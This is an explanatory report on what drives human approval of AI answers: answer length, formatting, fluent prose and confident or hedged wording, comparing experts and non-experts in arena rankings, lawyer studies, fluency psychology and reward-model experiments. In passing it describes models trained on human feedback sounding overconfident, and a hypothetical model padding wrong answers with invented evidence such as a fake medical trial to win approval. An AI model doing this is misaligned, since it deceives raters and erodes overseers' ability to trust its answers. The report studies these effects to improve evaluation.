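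Among answers of below-average length, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Voters who want complete answers would produce this pattern, because the first extra paragraph usually adds more information than the tenth, but so would voters who like long answers for their own sake and eventually tire of them.

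Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. When people voted after a single exchange, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning the vote, compared with 7.4% when they voted after several. After controlling for length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The association with length differed much less between the two groups, at 10.9% and 7.7%, and that difference could be due to chance. Voters who have watched a model follow instructions and respond to corrections may rely less on how its answers look. However, users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or been different sorts of people. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore propose an experiment that randomly adds or removes formatting while keeping the content the same.

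### How adjusting for length can remove quality

Adjusting for a feature is a mistake when that feature is part of the quality we are trying to measure. Statisticians call this over-control, and a small example shows how misleading the result can be.

Suppose models X and Y answer the same 100 questions. A complete answer takes 400 words and an incomplete one 200. Only X's answer is complete on 48 questions, only Y's is complete on eight, and on the other 44 both are complete or neither is. The voters don't care about length. When only one answer is complete, they pick it 70% of the time, and otherwise they choose at random. X should win about 58 of the 100 votes.

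X wins half the time when the two answers are equally long. Otherwise, the longer answer wins 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it. Adjusting for length therefore removes X's entire lead and ranks the two models equally, even though X gave a complete answer far more often.

Suppose instead that the extra 200 words are padding and the voters like long answers. The votes could be the same, which would produce the same adjusted ranking, but this time the ranking would be right. The votes and word counts don't distinguish the two situations.

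If adjustment removes a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that have correct answers. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after adjusting for length and language too. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation for all seven individual benchmarks they could use, and the full adjustment lowered it for six. None of the differences for formatting was large enough to rule out chance. The study therefore doesn't show that adjustment makes rankings worse, but it also gives no evidence that adjustment improves them.

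The lack of evidence matters because the adjustment changes the rankings a lot. The full version moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the site's own style control raised GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and dropped Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The comparison with the Epoch index included neither model, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.3 is the better of the two. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side.

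If longer answers get more approval because they are more complete, subtracting the effect of length from an approval gap would hide an improvement in the model.

### Lawyers and longer answers

Length can also complicate tests with experts, even though they can check the content. In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as analyzing a deposition or revising an indemnification clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions of each piece, following instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects. When shown two versions, the lawyers preferred the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time. But the version written to the higher standard was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so lawyers who simply liked length would usually have made the same choices as lawyers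 who recognized quality.

Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, meant to be longer than the excellent answer by the same number of words that the old version was shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would aim for 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 new judgments, each matched to a pair they had judged before.

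| Pair | Judgments | Excellent answer preferred before | Excellent answer preferred after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To turn these rates into an estimate, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it, and that everything else about the pair stayed the same. Writing L for the contribution of length and Q for the contribution of everything else:

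before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Half the difference between the two rates gives an L of 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. The excellent answers had started 20.3 points above chance, so about 66% of that advantage was associated with length. This estimate is imprecise, as its 95% interval runs from roughly 44% to 94% and doesn't account for similarities between judgments on the same task.

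The assumption that everything else stayed the same is doubtful, because Claude wrote new text. With more room, an "intermediate" memo may cover issues that the first version left out, which would give the lawyers a good reason to change their minds. Suppose the excellent answers lost 10 points because of this improvement alone. Length would then account for only 8.3 of the original 20.3 points, or 41%. If Claude instead filled the space with repetition, the new versions were worse apart from their length, and the calculation understates how much the lawyers liked length.

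The original data also suggest that the lawyers responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. They preferred the higher-quality answer 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length difference and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest, where the answers differed by at least 962 words.

The lawyers also worked quickly, taking a median of just under two minutes to compare two pieces of legal work. Yang and colleagues suggest that part of this speed may come from shortcuts such as favoring the longer document. Experts who skim two long memos use little of their expertise, so for that judgment they may be in nearly the same position as laypeople.

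### Whether non-experts give length more weight

Longer answers widen the expertise difference, D, only if they raise approval more among non-experts than among experts. If they raise approval by 8 points in both groups, each group's approval gap grows by 8 points and D stays the same. Evidence that non-experts like long answers is therefore not enough to explain why they approve more answers than experts do.

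Extra length can raise non-experts' approval rate more than experts' even if both groups like length equally. In the previous section's example, half the answers are correct, non-experts approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and experts approve 90% and 10%. Suppose extra length makes every answer seem better to both groups by 0.3 on the scale used for d′. The non-experts' approval rate then rises from 60% to 70%, but the experts' rises only from 50% to 55%, so D grows from 10 points to about 14. The experts were already fairly sure about most answers, so making each one seem slightly better changes few of their verdicts. We should therefore measure the effect of length relative to the effect of correctness in each group.

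*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length (about 100 or 50 words), the factual errors and the quality of the English. Crowdworkers and a group of 20 "experts" then chose between pairs of answers. The 2023 preprint reports the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The percentages below, calculated from those ratings, are the expected share of wins for the first answer in each pair, counting a tie as half a win.

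| First answer against second answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words, against correct, 50 words | 67% | 68% |
| Correct, 100 words, against several major errors, 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| Several major errors, 100 words, against correct, 50 words | 58% | 31% |

When both answers were correct, crowdworkers and experts favored the longer one about equally. But crowdworkers preferred a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one, and experts did the opposite. On these figures, the crowdworkers' main problem was that they gave errors too little weight, so length decided more of their votes.

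The longer version gained an average of about 93 rating points from the crowdworkers and 154 from the experts across all six kinds of answer. Wu and Aji nevertheless describe the experts as the group least biased toward length, based on how often each group chose the longer answer. The two measures can differ because the crowdworkers' votes were less consistent, which makes the ratings calculated from those votes closer together. This is another reason to compare the effects of length and correctness within each group, rather than only comparing the effect of length between groups.

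Even when asked about accuracy separately, both groups still rated long error-free answers as more accurate than short error-free ones, by 93 points among crowdworkers and 140 among experts.

The study can't establish how expertise affects judgments of length. Wu and Aji deliberately chose questions that required no special knowledge, and their experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in the questions' subjects. Some of the major errors were absurd, such as advice to relieve stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day or practicing "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Missing these errors suggests inattention more than a lack of knowledge. The experts also judged only 200 of the 5,280 possible comparisons, so their ratings are imprecise.

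A limited search found no data from 2025 or 2026 that split the effects of length or formatting by raters' expertise. Scale AI classifies its users' education from their résumés but reports the effects of style only for all users together. Compar:IA's published votes don't include information about who cast them, and the study of lawyers included no laypeople. The meta-analysis of teaching materials tested whether learners' prior knowledge changed the benefit of headings and emphasis and found no evidence that it did, but learning from a text is a different task from judging whether it is true. Whether length explains a difference between experts and non-experts therefore still has to be tested in each case.

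### Applying the test to an approval gap

Investigators of an approval gap have an advantage over an arena, because they know which answers are correct. They can put correctness into the equation, so that length no longer gets credit for it:

log-odds of approval = a + b·(correct) + g·(length)

Here b is how much more readily raters approve correct answers than wrong ones, and g is how much more readily they approve an answer that is one standard deviation longer. Researchers should fit the equation separately to ratings from experts and non-experts who rated the same answers, then divide g by b in each group.

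With the approval rates above, b is about 4.4 for experts and 1.8 for non-experts. If g were 0.5 in both groups, one standard deviation of length would count for 11% as much as correctness among experts and 28% as much among non-experts. Length would then help explain why non-experts approve more wrong answers, even though g is the same for both groups.

The investigator can then estimate how much of the unexplained six points length could account for. In the earlier example, non-experts would be expected to approve 52% of the new version's answers based on the old error rates, but they approved 58%. Suppose that, at equal correctness, they approve 48% of short answers and 60% of long ones, and that the share of long answers has risen from a third to two-thirds. Approval should then rise from 52% to 56%, so length could account for four of the six points, and the other two would need another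 explanation.

Those four points may reflect a learned surface habit, but they have other possible explanations. The longer answers may be more complete or easier to follow, which correctness alone does not capture. They may also be more persuasive. If the model has learned to add material such as an invented medical trial to its wrong answers, those answers will be longer, and the length term will absorb part of the persuasive effect. An investigator who adjusted for length and found no remaining effect could then wrongly conclude that the model had not learned to persuade.

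Fitting the equation separately to correct and wrong answers provides a preliminary test of whether raters simply prefer longer answers. Such a preference should raise approval of both, while extra approval only for long wrong answers suggests that their arguments are responsible. But long and short answers will also differ in ways that nobody has measured. To separate length from content, investigators need both groups to rate matched rewrites, which shorten or lengthen an answer while keeping its claims.

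## Testing for the effect of fluent prose

In the running example, longer answers could account for four of the six unexplained points in the non-experts' approval gap. Smoother prose might account for some of the other two. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take in information, which for a written answer mostly means how easy it is to read. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) reviews evidence that people like things more, and believe statements more readily, when perceiving them feels easy.

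### From easy reading to approval

Suppose a rater finds an answer easy to read but doesn't notice why. The rater takes the ease as a sign that the answer is true, or that they have understood it, so they approve it without looking for mistakes.

Subject knowledge should interrupt this process, because a rater who knows the right answer should notice the conflict while reading, and one who knows the field should know which claim to check. But neither always happens. Repeating a statement makes it easier to take in, and *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) describes earlier evidence that repetition makes people more receptive to a claim even when they know enough to judge it. Experts can also overrate their understanding. In *The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016), more educated people accurately judged how well they could explain familiar topics, but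 not topics from their college major.

Trusting text that is easy to read is often reasonable, because text is easier to read when it is coherent and fits what we already know. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) argues that people learn this link between ease and truth from experience. In one experiment, changing the link during a learning phase reversed people's usual tendency to trust what is easy to read. As with length, a language model weakens the link if it writes smoothly whether it is right or wrong.

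### One wrong answer in two versions

Suppose someone asks whether boiling tap water removes nitrate, a contaminant that can harm infants. It doesn't, because the water boils away and the nitrate stays behind. Here are two versions of the same wrong answer:

- **Clumsy:** Nitrate, by boiling of the water for ten minutes, is removed, the reason being that with the steam it leaves.
- **Smooth:** Boiling the water for ten minutes removes the nitrate, because the nitrate then leaves the water along with the steam.

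Both versions have 20 words, make the same claims and use nearly the same vocabulary. If more laypeople approve the smooth one, length and layout can't be the reason. Adding a sentence about how many households worry about nitrate would change the length, and replacing "leaves" with "volatilizes" would change the vocabulary. The new word might make the answer sound more learned but harder to read, so varied vocabulary, which was associated with more votes in Compar:IA, is a different feature from fluency.

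Clarity is hard to separate from fluency because the smooth version also states its claim more plainly, which may help a chemist spot the error sooner. If smooth wording mainly helps readers see what an answer claims, it should lower approval of the wrong answer and raise approval of a correct one. If readers mistake ease of reading for truth, smooth wording should raise approval of both.

### Legibility and judged truth

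In a classic experiment, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied how easy statements were to see without changing the wording. They had 229 undergraduates judge 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background, some in clearly visible blue or red and others in fainter green, yellow or light blue. Participants judged the clearer statements true more often than chance would predict, and the fainter ones about as often as chance.

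The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition has a larger effect, which an earlier meta-analysis put at 0.49, and researchers have studied it far more. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies of repetition with 31,184 participants. But repeating a claim also makes it familiar, so those studies are weaker evidence about the effect of a single answer's style.

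Legibility may not reliably affect whether people judge a statement true. In two online experiments, Aktepe and Heck (2025, *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*) varied the color contrast of statements. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but they did not judge them true more often. Sudden switches from hard-to-read to easy-to-read text made no difference either. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than researchers had thought.

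Font and contrast are only two of the things that can make text easy to process. *Processing of veracity cues* (2025) takes the distinction between them from the psychologists Alter and Oppenheimer, whose 2009 review is a standard reference on fluency. Neither font nor contrast involves sentence structure, which is what differs between the two nitrate answers. A failure to replicate the color effect therefore weakens the case that fluent prose has an effect, but doesn't settle the question.

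Hard-to-read text might also make people more careful. Alter and colleagues found that people judged reasoning problems more accurately when the font was hard to read, but *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that others have struggled to replicate this. It adds that both the original study and a later attempt measured only accuracy, so they could have missed a change in people's overall readiness to say yes. An investigator comparing clumsy and smooth answers should therefore report discrimination (how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones) separately from lenience (how readily they approve answers overall).

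### Irrelevant neuroscience in bad explanations

Readers can also overestimate how well they understand something, an error called the illusion of understanding. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018), people's sense of understanding often has little to do with whether an explanation is accurate. They even prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing being explained.

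Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* with groups that differed in expertise. One item concerned the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans link the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that doesn't help explain it.

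Every group rated the good explanations above the bad ones, but the groups responded differently to the added neuroscience. The table follows the summary in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024).

| Group | Participants | Effect of irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 81 | Raised ratings of bad explanations |
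| Students in a cognitive neuroscience class | 22 | Raised ratings of bad explanations |
| Neuroscience experts | 48 | Did not raise ratings of bad explanations, and lowered ratings of good ones |

If we treated high ratings as approvals, these results would produce a positive expertise difference, D, even though no AI model was involved. Part of D would come from the experts marking down good explanations, not from the non-experts' mistakes. Taking a class in cognitive neuroscience did not visibly protect the students.

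Väth and colleagues then ran their own preregistered version online with 430 people at six levels of expertise. They put the neuroscience in a separate sentence, so the explanation kept the same wording. The extra sentence raised ratings most among people with the least expertise. The multipliers below, calculated from their final model, show how the sentence changed the odds of a higher rating.

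| Expertise | Participants | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

Giving a good explanation instead of a bad one roughly doubled the odds. For people with only a high school diploma, adding one irrelevant sentence therefore had about the same effect as improving the explanation. The figures for each education level are approximate because the model assumes that the effect changes by an equal step from one level to the next.

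Unlike the original study, the replication by Väth and colleagues found no significant sign that the sentence helped bad explanations more than good ones. In an experiment with college students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) also found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and bad explanations. We would expect greater lenience to produce a general increase like this, whereas the 2008 result looks more like a loss of discrimination.

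The experts in the online study resisted the irrelevant neuroscience, but there was no clear evidence that they were better at recognizing an empty explanation, because expertise did not significantly widen the difference between ratings of good and bad explanations. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) tested 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy, and expertise seemed to protect people only in their own fields.

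Results also vary with the topic. Väth and colleagues gave the curse-of-knowledge item to 887 biology and biochemistry students over many years. On a scale from −2 to 2, the students rated the good explanation 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while their rating of the bad one hardly changed (−0.04 without and 0.07 with). The pattern stabilized only after about 400 ratings. A test of fluency that uses a single question could therefore produce almost any result.

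### Whether satisfaction leads to approval

A meta-analysis that Väth and colleagues cite combined 60 experiments on laypeople and found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations. After outliers were removed, the effect was 0.28 in experiments that measured how satisfying or good people found an explanation, or how well they felt they understood it. The effect was only 0.09 in experiments that measured whether people agreed or found the material convincing. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

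In one experiment that shows the illusion of understanding, adding irrelevant neuroscience to the description of a study raised people's reported understanding by 0.94 standard deviations but did not change their ability to find a flaw in the study. The wording of the rating question therefore matters, because asking "Is this a good answer?" encourages raters to report satisfaction and may produce a larger approval gap than asking "Is this answer correct?"

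Later studies have found little or no evidence for some related effects. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people to test whether a picture of a brain makes an article more credible. Combined with the original data, the replications showed an average effect of only 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, ran three preregistered experiments to test whether jargon from other sciences, such as irrelevant chemistry in a biological explanation, makes explanations more satisfying. They found that it did not, and suggest that the effect may be weakening over time.

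It is also debatable how much these experiments show about fluent prose, because adding neuroscience makes a text longer and probably harder to read. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015) found that length did not fully explain the higher ratings, and that technical terms raised ratings no more than plain references to the brain did. The experiments are good evidence that non-experts can feel satisfied by an empty explanation and that experts in the field resist this, but only indirect evidence that smoother sentences would have the same effect.

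### How readers rate AI-edited prose

Recent studies of AI-edited writing test this more directly. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 improve passages from language technology papers written before ChatGPT's release. Twenty researchers in that field then compared 200 unlabeled pairs of originals and revisions, with two researchers judging each pair.

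| Quality | Preference for the AI revision (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.10 (within chance) |

The specialists found the revisions easier to read but hardly more trustworthy. We would expect this if subject knowledge keeps readers from trusting a text more because it is easy to read. We would also expect it if fluent prose has little effect on anyone's trust, and the study had no lay readers whose ratings could separate the two explanations. The specialists also judged trustworthiness rather than correctness, and the passages came from published papers, so there were no known errors to catch.

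Readers found the revisions clearer even though they had longer words, more elaborate sentences and less varied vocabulary. A standard readability formula, based on word and sentence length, could therefore show no improvement or even a decline. The prompts often included a request for clarity, and Miletić and Falk chose the test pairs from those that differed most, so typical revisions may have a smaller effect. GPT-3.5 also often removed references, which changed the content as well as the style.

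Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can also affect how they judge it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants chose among research abstracts written by a person, edited by a language model, or generated by one. The edited version was preferred by 45%, and each of the others by 27–28%. Most of that preference came from participants who knew how each abstract had been produced, 55% of whom chose the edited one. Some readers said it combined human substance with clear language, which they may have inferred partly from the label. Raters' stated opinions of AI prose also poorly predict how they will judge it unlabeled. In Miletić and Falk's study, the ratings overall favored AI writing, but the five researchers interviewed afterwards mostly spoke negatively of it.

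### What fluency predicts

If fluency explains part of an approval gap, smoother wording should raise approval of both correct and wrong answers, especially among people who know less about the subject. The effect should appear whether the text was written by a person or a model, even a model not trained on human approval.

Percentages can mislead when testing the first prediction. Suppose non-experts approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones when both are clumsily worded. If smooth wording makes every answer seem better by 0.2 on the scale used for d′, approval rises by five percentage points for correct answers and by eight for wrong ones, which had more room to rise. An investigator who looked only at percentage points might think that smooth wording had specifically helped the wrong answers.

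| Result of smoothing the answers | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| All answers seem better | 85% | 48% | 1.09 |
| Only wrong answers seem better | 80% | 48% | 0.89 |
| Readers understand the claims better | 85% | 35% | 1.42 |

Only the second row fits a general preference for fluent prose. The third would be evidence against that preference, and would suggest that the rewriting hid errors or changed an argument. The fourth would show that the smoother version helped people judge the answers.

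The expertise prediction fails if smoothing shifts experts' impressions as much as non-experts' on the d′ scale. Fluency might still raise approval in both groups, but knowledge would not be reducing its effect. If smoothing raised approval only for the trained model's answers, and not for answers by people or by the model before feedback training, ease of reading would be a poor explanation, and something else in the trained model's answers would have to be responsible.

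A null result is informative only if the smooth versions were easier to read. Aktepe and Heck checked this by measuring reading time, and the same check works for whole answers. Investigators can also use it before rewriting anything. If raters find the old and new models' answers equally clear, and read answers of the same length equally fast, smoother prose is unlikely to explain why the gap grew.

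The test also needs nearly 10,000 independent ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in approval, or about 1,600 to detect a five-point difference. Having the same people rate many answers can reduce those numbers, but each rater should see only one version of any answer, since seeing both would draw attention to the wording. A study with a few hundred ratings could rule out a large effect of fluency but could not determine whether fluency explains the last two points.

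## Testing for confident and hedged wording

A change in how sure the answers sound could explain the six extra points in the running example, as could longer answers or smoother sentences. Confident wording can raise approval because raters who can't check a claim may take it as a sign of competence. Hedged wording can also raise approval, because an answer may claim so little that raters find nothing to object to, even though it is wrong by a strict answer key.

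### Three wordings of one answer

Suppose someone asks whether three hours in boiling water makes jars of plain green beans safe to keep in a cupboard. It doesn't, because botulism spores can survive boiling, so the beans need the higher temperature of a pressure canner. Suppose also that the model leans toward "yes" and is right about half the time when it is this unsure. The table shows three ways it could answer, with invented approval rates for a panel of non-experts.

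| Wording | Answer | Non-experts approving | Strict key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Yes, three hours of boiling definitely makes them safe. | 70% | Wrong |
| Calibrated | I think three hours of boiling is enough, but there's about an even chance that I'm wrong. | 35% | Wrong |
| Evasive | Boiling is enough for some jars of beans, though a lot depends on the recipe. | 60% | Wrong |

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives each of 100 answers "about an even chance" of being correct, about 50 should be correct. A calibrated model can therefore give wrong answers, and scoring them only as right or wrong ignores the uncertainty it stated.

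The evasive answer is literally true, since boiling is enough for pickled beans. Raters who look for false statements will find none, even though the answer key requires a "no". Experts may approve it for the same reason, which would raise both groups' approval gaps but leave the expertise difference, D, small. The confident answer should mostly fool people who don't know about botulism, so it would also increase D.

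### Experiments on confident and hedged answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, added hedges to some medical answers and kept the rest of the text the same. Their 404 participants, all American crowdworkers, each answered eight yes-or-no questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw responses from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, a random half of the responses began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

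If we treat agreeing with the system as approving its answer, we can estimate the true and false approval rates (TPR and FPR). Because the system was right exactly half the time:

TPR = agreement + accuracy − 50%

FPR = agreement − accuracy + 50%

| Hedges | Participants | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 95% | 67% |
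| First-person | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 98% | 52% |
| Impersonal | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 96% | 60% |

The last two columns are rough because the published averages come from a statistical model rather than raw counts. But they fit an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that first-person hedges improved accuracy by making people rely less on wrong answers.

That result is surprising at first, because the hedges were random and gave no clue about which answers were wrong. But they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Their accuracy was about the same on both (75.7% and 73.6%), so occasional hedges may have made them more careful with all the answers. Raters who have no time or means to check would gain nothing from random hedges and would approve fewer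 answers.

The evidence that first-person and impersonal hedges have different effects is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the exact phrasing matters, because only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect compared with no hedges. But agreement did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, and within the impersonal group it fell from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group.

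*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of a model's uncertainty is conveyed to its readers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these often help predict whether its answer is correct. In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

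Steyvers and colleagues then paired correct answers with wrong ones and measured how often the correct answer received the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities reached 75–78%, but the readers' estimates reached only 59–60%. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' mistakes that was missing from their explanations.

In the second experiment, 179 other people saw answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each step down in stated confidence clearly lowered readers' confidence for all three models. The explanations also came in three lengths. Longer ones raised readers' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with answers that gave no reasons.

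This experiment did not isolate tone as cleanly as the one by Kim and colleagues, because the models wrote a new explanation for each level of confidence. In one physics example, two carts stick together after a collision, and the correct answer is that they have the same velocity. The short "not sure" version suggested that the carts' velocities might differ. Readers could have lost confidence because of that suggestion as well as the opening words.

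### Comparing experts and non-experts

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) offers the most direct comparison between ordinary raters and more careful ones. The researchers had five models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, using hidden instructions to make them sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves, serving as the "experts". If an answer with no marked error counts as approved, D is the difference between the crowdworkers' and the researchers' error rates.

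| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 points |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 points |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 points |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which contained the most. But the instructions changed the answers' content as well as their tone. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which left less room for error. The sample was also small. The 300 answers covered five writing styles, or about 60 answers each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The researchers were also not specialists in the topics, so they may have caught more errors than the crowdworkers by taking more care rather than by knowing more.

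Other evidence on expertise is indirect. Steyvers and colleagues split participants by how well they expected to do on each topic. The group that expected to do better was slightly better at telling right GPT-3.5 answers from wrong ones (60.0% against 57.9%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. This result is weak evidence about real expertise, because self-declared experts in Hartmann's study of pronouns did no better than other crowdworkers.

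In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people with less investment expertise moved further toward an AI system's investment advice. The experiment varied how personal the advice was, not how confident it sounded, so it shows only that non-experts can be easier to sway in general. The more expert participants followed the advice less but rated the system higher on moral trust. A trust survey could therefore rank the two groups in the opposite order from their decisions, which is a reason to collect verdicts on answers.

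### Whether hedging can raise approval

Openly admitting doubt mostly seems to lower approval of a model's answers. It did in the experiments by Kim, Steyvers and their colleagues, and raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues gave the cautious answers the lowest quality scores. If hedging does raise approval, it probably does so through vagueness, as in the evasive answer about beans, and not through phrases like "I'm not sure".

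The nearest evidence on vague wording comes from reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of four reward models and found that the models favored vague statements more often than people did. AI judges also overvalued vagueness. A developer who trains on such scores could therefore get vaguer answers than the human raters wanted. The study did not test whether raters approve evasive answers that are wrong according to an answer key, and a limited search found no experiment that did.

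An investigator can identify evasive responses by asking a separate group of readers what answer each response gives. If they can't tell, the response is evasive. Suppose 10 of 100 responses are evasive, all 10 are wrong according to the answer key, and non-experts approve six of them. This adds six points to the non-experts' approval gap. If experts also approve six, these responses add nothing to D, and the rating question may be at fault. It should ask whether the response answers the user correctly.

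### How a dislike of hedging reaches the model

Training on human feedback (RLHF) can turn a small preference among raters into a consistent habit in the model. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public preference datasets for expressions of certainty and doubt. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that lost a comparison and 4.47% of those that won. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in losing texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters did not reward emphatic confidence either.

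A reward model trained on these collections showed the same preference much more strongly. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, followed by different opening phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A language model trained on these scores would score highest by stating everything plainly. An investigator who counts only words like "definitely" could miss this change, because the main sign would be the disappearance of "I'm not sure".

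Newer reward models share the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one from the earlier study. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank answers in this order:

1. correct and direct
2. correct but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and direct

All five models ranked a wrong answer without a warning above the same wrong answer with one, the reverse of the expected order. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

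Fein and colleagues partly corrected this by removing the direction in the reward models' internal activity that corresponded to hedging. Afterwards, the models preferred hedged answers more often when the answer was wrong, and still preferred direct ones when they had identified the right answer. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The researchers did not train any language models with the corrected rewards, so the study doesn't show how much those models' answers would improve.

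Language models also tend to sound surer after RLHF. Zhou and colleagues found that the GPT and Llama 2 models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while the base versions did the opposite. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared stated confidence before and after RLHF and found that the trained models were consistently overconfident on five sets of questions. These models are now old, and calibration may have improved. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident on open-ended questions.

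RLHF may not be the only cause of confident wording. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has written an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports that answer, much as people become surer of a choice after making it. AI editing can also remove doubt from a text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models passed two texts about artificial sweeteners from one to another about a hundred times, and hedged language became more assertive. Readers of the resulting versions trusted them more than other readers trusted the originals. Anyone who uses an AI model to smooth clumsy answers for a fluency test should therefore check that the hedges are still there.

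### Separating calibration from tone

Confident wording can be a useful guide to whether an answer is correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them correct, and raters with no other information approve every answer that sounds confident.

| When the model sounds sure | Answers approved | TPR | FPR | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly when it is right | 50 | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| On a random half of the answers | 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
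| Always | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50 points |

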